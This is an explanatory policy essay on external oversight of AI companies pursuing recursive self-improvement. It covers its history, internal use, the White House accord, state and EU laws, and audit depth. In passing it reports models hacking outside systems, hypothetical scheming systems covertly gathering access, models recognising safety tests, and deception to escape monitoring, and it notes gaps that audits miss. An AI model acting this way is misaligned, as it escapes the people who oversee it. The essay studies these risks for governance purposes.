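# External oversight of companies building self-improving AI: whether to require it, and what it would need to know

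## What recursive self-improvement is and what oversight can mean

Recursive self-improvement happens when artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, now use their own models to write code, run experiments and check results for the next models. External oversight means scrutiny of that work by a person or body that does not answer to the company's management, with or without the power to stop the work. People disagree about whether to require such oversight, partly because they use both terms loosely.

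### From one machine to a whole company

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed this would happen in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

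Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (the fuller passage appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). People who quote him often leave out that condition. In the 1962 essay, he wanted there eventually to be only one of these machines, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that rival machines would come into conflict.

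The philosopher David Chalmers later broke the argument into steps in *The Singularity* (2010), so that a critic could see which claims to dispute. The steps are that there will be AI of human level, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, which a critic might well doubt. Each step also holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Oversight with the power to stop work would be a form of active prevention.

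Good had one machine designing the next. Later writers were more specific. Cunningham (2026) lists dated uses of the term in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" of 2007, a program designed to understand and modify itself. At AI companies today, a model writes training code, tries out variations and generates data. Engineers combine that work with their own and train a different model, which then takes over the same jobs and does them better. This improves the company's research operation without any single program having to rewrite itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks sceptically what the "self" in the phrase is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says in a footnote that the word is structural and means only that the process refers back to itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*,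 likewise treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may include human researchers, laboratories and computing infrastructure.

The term therefore has two meanings, which Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has named. In the "maximalist" sense, an AI system can autonomously design its own successor. In the "prosaic" sense, AI makes the companies that build it more productive, and the gains compound. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Clark, uses the term only in the maximalist sense and states that the company has not yet reached that point. A company can thus truthfully deny having reached recursive self-improvement in the maximalist sense even when it is far along in the prosaic sense.

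Fast progress alone does not show that the loop is feeding on itself. Burtsev models the difference with three quantities. A gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research at some rate *a*. Only a fraction of that potential, χ, survives testing and integration to reach the next system. Meanwhile each gain uses up easier discoveries, so that further progress gets harder at a rate σ. What matters is the ratio

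R = χa / σ.

When R is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and when R is below 1, it fades. For example, with the invented values *a* = 3 and σ = 2, a company that carries half of the potential gain over to its next model has R = 0.75, so the effect fades. If it carries over 80 percent, R is 1.2 and the effect grows.

In this model, buying more chips or hiring more researchers speeds everything up without changing R. A company with R slightly above 1 may at first look the same as one having a good year, so an overseer cannot tell them apart from a chart of test scores. The overseer also has to look at the industry as a whole, because improvements spread between companies and an industry can pass the threshold while every company in it stays below. Slow human review also lowers χ, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to cut back on review.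 The model is deliberately minimal, and existing tests do not yet measure how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of the research that follows.

### The stages of AI research

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do parts of AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. For oversight, it helps to add a fifth stage, the decision to adopt a result in the next model. At each stage AI can assist, lead or close the loop. These grades roughly follow *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers that sorts systems by whether a person reviews each change, audits the outcomes or does neither.

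| Stage | AI assists | AI leads | AI closes the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Suggests hypotheses, from which a researcher picks | Picks the hypotheses, within a goal that people set | Sets the research agenda |
| Experiment design | Writes code that a researcher reads | Designs the whole test, and people approve the plan | Designs tests that nobody approves |
| Running | Flags faults in a training run | Repairs and restarts runs, and people read the reports | Spends computing power with nobody watching |
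| Analysis | Draws charts and finds patterns | Writes the conclusions, and people check them | Feeds its conclusions straight into new experiments |
| Adoption | Gathers evidence for the people who decide | Recommends a change, and people sign it off | Builds the change into its successor |

Progress is uneven across the rows. Coding, a large part of experiment design, is far along. Anthropic, for example, attributes most of its new code to Claude. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment on research ideas, in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on standard tests and in some cases beat human experts. They find little data on how well AI can manage a large training run, where engineers rely on rules of thumb and intervene as they go.

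In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI led a research project from the hypotheses to the analysis. People wrote the scoring rubric and chose the problem, an open one in AI safety that was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A team of Claude agents then proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment to test them, and shared what they found. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

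Chen and colleagues separate bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the test. Nearly all the work they survey is bounded, and a person still audits the results.

In the limiting case, a closed loop, AI proposes, tests and adopts improvements to its successor without human involvement. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement itself in nearly these words, which puts it on the maximalist side. Under this definition, a company could hand all the work in the first four rows of the table to AI, and the loop would remain open as long as a person approved each change at the end. How effective that approval is as a check depends on whether the person understands the change. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic,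 where an automated reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged.

### Why internal use matters

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers what happens inside frontier developers only as far as those companies publish it. Internal use is a company's use of its own models, including models it never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from public release. Companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models designed to comply with any request. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code, starting training runs or directing other AI systems. Outsiders have little to observe, because internal use doesn't produce the user complaints, press coverage and tests by rivals that follow a public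 release. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, describes a single report on the companies' work towards self-improving AI as "a rare look".

A company can use a new model to help develop its successor months before it releases the new model or decides not to. If the model has a flaw that the company's testers missed, it will already have helped produce the successor's code, training data and perhaps safety tests by the time a rule tied to release applies. Kwon and Casper make this point by calling internal use "upstream" of release.

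In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe two ways this could go badly. In one, a company unknowingly automates its research with a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the system gathers access and resources. In the other, the system behaves as intended, but rapid private progress gives the company power that no government has noticed and no democratic institution can check. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies currently use AI internally. They also expect competition to make companies release less, so some of the most capable models may only ever be used inside the companies that built them.

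Laws that treat AI as a product tend to miss its use inside the company that built it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would have allowed enforcement only after a company released a system externally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do cover internal use. But according to Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, they entitle the state to summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, provide no independent means of checking, and leave undefined some of the terms that determine who must report. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site, and drug companies file trial plans with the Food and Drug Administration before they test anything on patients. AI regulators need information to know where to look, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

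### Forms of oversight, from a promise to a ban

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and having informed control over it. They use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow or widen this gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's, but they also produce far more work to check, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

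The definition suggests asking who holds the information and who can stop the work under any oversight arrangement. There is little agreement on the answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to draft practical guidance with developers and government safety bodies, starts from the view that nearly everyone wants a new kind of oversight but there is no consensus on its form.

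Voluntary promises are the weakest form of oversight. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level. The company holds all the information, judges whether a model has reached that level, and is the only party that can stop development. Strictly speaking, this is self-restraint rather than external oversight, since no outsider is involved.

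Disclosure gives outsiders information that the company has selected and written up, such as incident reports or summaries of risk. The company still decides whether to continue, though an alarming disclosure may bring pressure from the public, investors or its own staff.

An independent auditor is a private body outside the company that checks the company's claims against evidence and reports the result. The auditor sees more than the public does, but usually on terms the company has agreed to, and it cannot halt anything. For example, Anthropic commissioned the evaluation group METR to estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

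Continuous supervision covers the time between audits. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a long period with access like an employee's, and a public inspector could do the same. Either would learn of a change at about the same time as the company's staff. A private evaluator may only be able to raise the alarm, while an inspector with legal authority might be able to order a halt.

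Under licensing, an activity is forbidden until a public authority permits it, and the authority can later withdraw permission. The company has to hand over information to get a licence. But an official who relies on the company's own application may understand the work less well than an embedded evaluator who has no power over the company.

Under a prohibition, governments forbid the activity outright. Officials no longer have to judge whether a particular project is safe, but they do have to find out whether anyone is doing it in secret, including in other countries. Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Each government can stop work only within its own jurisdiction, so serious proposals involve international agreement. Much depends on what the ban would cover. The physics professor in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'*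 (2026) applies the phrase "the worst idea in the history of humanity" only to full autonomy. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the campaigning Future of Life Institute, calls for an immediate limit on companies' use of recursive self-improvement, which could fall well short of a ban.

Four positions on what to require draw on these forms of oversight. Some people would leave the decision to companies, arguing that those who build the systems understand them best and can adjust safeguards faster than any legislature. Supporters of disclosure would require companies to let independent auditors check their work, but would let the companies decide whether to proceed. Supporters of licensing want a public authority to approve the riskiest work before it begins, supervise it, and have the power to stop it. Supporters of prohibition want governments to agree to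 ban recursive self-improvement entirely.

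## The case for leaving the decision to companies

Leaving the decision to companies is the current policy of the United States federal government. Its supporters don't usually deny that AI carries risks, but they argue that a public authority with power over AI research would do more damage than it prevented, and that companies have strong reasons of their own to be careful. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of several AI companies put this view into a short written agreement.

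### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with six executives. Five came from companies that develop frontier models: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth was Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a large group of signatories, but it names only him and the six executives. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

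Much of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then commits to four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into outside computer systems.
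2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's monitoring covers training, so it reaches some internal use, which many laws on AI products do not. But the signatories did not list automated AI research among the areas to watch. Each company picks its own auditor, the auditor reports to the company's board, and nobody outside can order the company to stop. Stan notes that the accord has no penalties and no timeline, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested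 that about ten people would watch over it. Within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The people involved disagree about how much the accord settles. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Companies had already taken or promised some of these steps, though they may not keep those promises.

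Trump defended this approach by saying that he would "never stifle" a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, that the United States was ahead of China, and that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. He added that the Department of Justice and the FBI already provide regulation, as Kinnard (2026) reported in *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, favours rules made sector by sector, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Sector rules suit a medical or banking product better than a company's research on its own next model, which no existing sector regulator covers.

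The accord followed a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share advanced models. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order. But he told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks are not enough and that government needs the power to block dangerous releases. That power would still not apply to a model that a company used only internally.

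### Developers know most

Trump's remark about complexity has a respected precedent in economics. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, so a central authority cannot collect it in time to act on it. An AI company's engineers may know which training run behaved oddly last week, or which safety test a model has learned to recognise. A regulator might learn this months later and write a rule for methods the company had already dropped. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave an example after the White House lunch, saying that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in a House AI task force report less than two years old.

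The best reply is that a company can know about a danger without having a reason to act on it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company that takes most of the profit from a risky step but bears only part of the harm will accept more risk than the public would, however well it understands the model.

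Hayek's argument is a good reason to let engineers choose their technical methods, but a weaker reason to let their employer decide how much risk other people should bear. The developers' advantage in knowledge may also shrink as AI takes over more of the research and their staff lose touch with the details.

### Delay costs lives and growth

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. If he is right, anything that delays AI research also delays new treatments. Economists have long complained that drug regulation does the same. Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that the flow of new drugs in the United States fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962, and that patients lost more than they gained. His critics pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962.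 But the worry remains that regulators will be too cautious, because an official who approves a harmful drug faces an inquiry, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know it was delayed.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the next generation of AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a safety review delays it by a month. In that month, 500,000 people would die whom the AI would have saved. But if the catastrophe the review guards against would kill all 8 billion people, the review would be expected to save more lives than are lost to the delay as long as it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 16,000.

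Opponents of oversight can accept these numbers and still object that an uninformed reviewer might not lower the probability at all. The disagreement is then about whether review works, which is a much better question than whether delay is harmful.

A rule aimed at recursive self-improvement would also leave hospitals free to use existing models, and new treatments would still need clinical trials. Supporters of speed might answer that the great medical gains would come from self-improvement itself. But in the month he signed the accord, Amodei, who made the optimistic forecast, called on leading companies to slow down.

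### The race with China

Trump describes AI as a contest with China that will have a winner, a loser and no "second place". The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full title begins *Winning the Race*, takes the same view. Recursive self-improvement strengthens the argument because, if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a small lead can grow into a large one. A country that stops for a six-month review may never catch up. The review also wouldn't make anyone much safer if the same research continued in China, where American officials cannot inspect it.

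However, a mistake can compound just as a lead can, and being first does not protect a country that builds a system it cannot control. Trump says the United States is "leading by a lot". If so, a few weeks of review would not lose the race. If the lead is small, theft becomes a serious threat, because a rival that steals a model catches up at once. A rule requiring companies to guard their models properly would help preserve the lead.

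Since 2023, China has required companies to pass security assessments and register many public chatbots, and its developers have remained competitive. This only partly answers the race argument, because the rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public.

Both countries can reason this way. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes two governments that each see the other as the problem. If each would rather race whatever the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back. If each would hold back once it was confident that the other would too, the obstacle is trust, and inspection could help. Which situation holds depends largely on how likely the winner is to be harmed by its own system. Talks between the two countries have so far produced a channel for handling AI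 incidents. The race argument is therefore strongest against a ban that the United States adopts alone, and weakest against an audit that lets the research continue.

### Licensing protects incumbents

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. A few large companies each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they organise, while the public has little reason to follow the details. Regulators also rely on the industry for expertise and often for their next jobs. Large companies can easily afford a compliance department whose cost would ruin a start-up.

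When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models, critics suspected that the motive was to limit competition. The investor Marc Andreessen made the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using an analogy from the economics of regulation. Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers supported it because it made them rich. Andreessen likens people sincerely worried about AI to the Baptists, and executives who want a government-approved cartel to the bootleggers.

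Airlines are the classic example of licensing that protects established companies from competition. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, and it did not admit a single new major carrier. The best reply is that new airlines entered the market once Congress ended the board's control over entry, even though they still needed a safety licence from a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The board had judged whether the market needed another airline, whereas the FAA judges whether an airline can fly safely, which gives established companies much less to exploit. A licence for AI research could likewise test for safety and apply only to companies that spend enormous sums on training, for which the paperwork would cost little compared with the chips.

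Capture is also a risk without a regulator. Stan relays reports that Zuckerberg came up with the White House accord and circulated the draft, and that Huang and administration officials helped shape it. If an industry could bend a licensing agency to its interests, it could presumably do the same to a voluntary agreement, especially one it wrote itself.

### The target is too speculative or vague

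Lawmakers may also be tempted to regulate something that does not exist. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from Salvaggio, though he is disputing the technical claim that AI is becoming able to improve itself, not arguing against regulation. He attributes much of AI's recent progress to training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. He argues that this progress does not show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

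He cites an experiment from summer 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents could handle the engineering but did badly at the rest of the work, failing to use feedback and continuing with approaches that had clearly stopped working.

Agents are changing quickly, so a policy that assumed they would stay as they were that summer could go out of date as fast as the House task force's report. How much AI has already accelerated research can be measured. It is also awkward for companies to call the danger speculative. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers fill such documents with remote possibilities, so the warning is weak evidence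 of how likely the danger is, but it does show that the company thought the risk worth telling investors about.

The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. A law that used the prosaic sense of recursive self-improvement, in which AI merely makes its developers more productive, might cover every company with a coding assistant. The maximalist sense, in which AI designs its own successor, might not cover anyone until it was too late. This is a serious problem for a licence or a ban, because people need to know in advance what the law forbids. A duty to report how much research AI is doing would work with a rougher definition, and the reports would provide some of the evidence that sceptics say is missing.

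### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed alternative to restriction appears in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, is enormously important but will change the world slowly because people and institutions need time to adapt. New methods may arrive quickly in a laboratory, but useful products take longer, and hospitals, courts and factories take longer still to reorganise around them. Society therefore has time to notice problems and respond.

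Narayanan and Kapoor think attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands will fail, since the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. They add that such attempts would leave society dependent on a handful of companies, so one failure could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to absorb harm and recover from it. For instance, email systems can block fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them. They also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more public research on risks. Since nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, they argue, governments should choose policies that help across many possible futures.

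This works well for harms that spread through society at the pace of adoption. It works less well for internal use, because a company can put a new model to work on its successor the same day, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor have since partly accepted this. They co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research rapidly leads to superintelligence. The two groups still disagreed about how likely that was, but they agreed that transparency and auditing are useful, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. It is therefore fair to cite Narayanan and Kapoor against licensing, but not against all external oversight.

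### Existing law as a substitute

If companies must pay for the harm they cause, they may not need a regulator to make them careful. Steven Shavell set out when this works in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and it costs little when nothing goes wrong. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the damage or might escape being sued. With recursive self-improvement, developers know more than officials, but the damage from the worst outcomes would exceed any company's assets.

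Suppose a project has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, and the company can pay at most *A*. The public's expected loss is *pH*, but the company expects to pay only *p* × min(*H*, *A*). If the harm would be $10 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, the company faces only a tenth of the expected loss, so it has too little reason to prevent the harm. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts, the company would pay nothing.

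For smaller harms, the law is still unsettled. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-crime statute and argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of unpredictable claims and of doubt about which laws apply. A court can sometimes forbid dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt, but someone has to know about the conduct and bring a case, which is difficult when the conduct happens inside a company. The law enforcement agencies on Trump's list have the same problem. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that deceive consumers and so might act on a broken public promise.

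Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, whose courts also require directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. The rule comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Shareholders can sue if the directors set up no system for reporting problems to the board, or set one up and knowingly ignored it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. An AI company's board might be open to a similar claim if it never asked about the safety of automated research. The board committee in the White House accord is roughly the kind of system the courts look for.

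Under this duty, Delaware judges expect directors to try to keep the company within the law, but they have been reluctant to punish directors for taking bad business risks. Food and aircraft makers have detailed safety laws to obey. Few such laws yet cover an AI company's internal research, so its directors have fewer legal requirements they could be faulted for ignoring. Shareholders sue over breaches of the duty on the company's behalf, and any money normally goes to the company rather than to the people it harmed. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. The case settled in 2021, three years after the first crash, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million.

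## The case for disclosure and independent audits

Lawsuits and directors' duties only help once somebody outside the company knows that something has gone wrong. Supporters of disclosure and audits therefore want government to make frontier developers publish how they manage the risks of their work, including internal work on the next model, and to have independent experts check what the companies publish. They would not require companies to get permission before building a model.

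### Information before rules

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has applied this position to recursive self-improvement. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), he complained that companies would automate AI research "almost entirely behind closed doors". He turned to policy in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

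Ball opposes safety standards for automated AI research for now, and thinks any written today would probably make companies' practices worse. He doubts that officials can write good technical standards when the effects of this research are so uncertain. He thinks it could produce noticeably better models every one or two months instead of every three or four in a mild case, or something like superintelligence within a few months to two years in an extreme one. Better AI will also change which safeguards are feasible and which are worth having.

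He gives little evidence for that last prediction, but technical rules for AI do go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of early rules that identified powerful models by the computing power used in their initial training, just before later stages of training began to matter more.

Uncertainty about which rules to write is a reason to gather more information. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, describes a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI called "radical optionality". Under it, governments would avoid overregulating in the short term but spend heavily on the institutions, information channels and legal authorities they might need later. Of these, Ball asks only for the information in his essay.

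Ball argues that disclosure is worth little unless somebody verifies it. If Walmart had to publish its income but nobody audited its accounts, investors could not tell whether the figure was right. AI companies are in roughly that position. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged within a day that the company had broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety policies. Ball took no side, but it bothered him that people could only argue about the allegation online because no trusted body could examine the evidence and settle the matter.

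### What the laws require

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosure. None of these laws makes a company ask permission before it trains a model or uses one internally.

| Law | What officials receive about internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
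| New York, RAISE Act | Summaries of risk assessments, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Periodic summaries of risk assessments and, from 2028, a redacted yearly audit, to the state's emergency agency | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A report on each released model, including its use in developing other models, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

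California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Two of the topics the framework must cover apply to automated research. The company must explain how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. Catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* points out that experiments in recursive self-improvement count as internal use before any public release.

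In practice, California learns less than this suggests. A company can set a different timetable for its summaries if it is reasonable, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law. The company must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to third parties, so a model used only internally never needs one. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already happened. The exception, which would cover some forms of scheming, is when a model deceives its developer, outside a test, to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But no provision requires companies to disclose how much of their research AI is doing. A company could hand most of its experiments to AI without telling California, unless it chose to discuss the change in a risk assessment.

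New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow much the same template. That template now underlies all three state laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois added the verification that Ball found missing. Under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists internal use among the subjects a company's framework must cover, so the audit should cover it too. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted report. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the company makes its own redactions before it sends the report to the attorney general and the emergency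 agency, so officials see only the redacted version. The company may remove whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets or security.

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Ball thinks the legislators were probably right to drop the audits, because the drafts didn't settle who would do them or who would check the auditors.

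The European rules come closest to requiring companies to report on automated AI research itself. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. Companies that sign the code must tell the AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. However, the report is due only when the company releases the model in Europe, so the AI Office gets it after any earlier internal use and may never get one for a model used only internally. Signatories must also use independent evaluators, but only if they can find qualified ones, as Brundage and colleagues note. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

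### Licensed private verifiers

A legislature can require checks without working out the technical details itself. Clark and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a way to do this in December 2019, in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and a law journal published the latest version in 2026. Hadfield and Clark think officials lack the skill to turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly. They also think that if industry bodies write the requirements instead, private people make choices about acceptable risk that belong to elected governments.

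They propose splitting the job between the government and private regulators. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every AI company in the field must buy the services of one of them. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, runs the tests and may impose penalties. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences. Companies may switch regulators, so the regulators compete on price and efficiency, but in theory not on leniency, because they all have to meet the same public standard.

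Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. A panel of experts licenses firms whose tests justify "high confidence" that terrorists could not get useful help from a model in making certain toxins. As attacks and tests improve, the panel revises what a firm must do to justify that confidence.

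Doing the same for automated research would be harder, because nobody has agreed on the outcome. Whether a model helps with a toxin has a clear answer, but people can disagree about whether a company has its AI researchers under control. The market would also be small. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition between regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a particular type of AI. Five frontier developers signed the White House accord, so a private regulator could easily depend on one or two clients.

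Under this scheme, the government licenses the private regulator rather than the developer, so the scheme still falls within the middle position. But if the private regulator can impose conditions that a developer must meet before it continues, the effect on the developer will be almost the same as if the government licensed it directly.

### How deep an audit goes

"Audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

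| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One AI system from the outside, plus some documents and interviews | Undisclosed models; differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, records of computing use and past decisions; staff across the company | Hidden training runs; long-running concealment |
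| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also the hardware, with unannounced inspections and logs that reveal tampering | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1 the auditors rely largely on what the company tells them and conclude little about internal use. At AAL-2 they reproduce some of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed the rules when they approved a release. AAL-3 is the first level at which they review major decisions, such as whether to start a training run, as the company makes them. AAL-4 is meant for situations where the auditors must assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat, such as verifying compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

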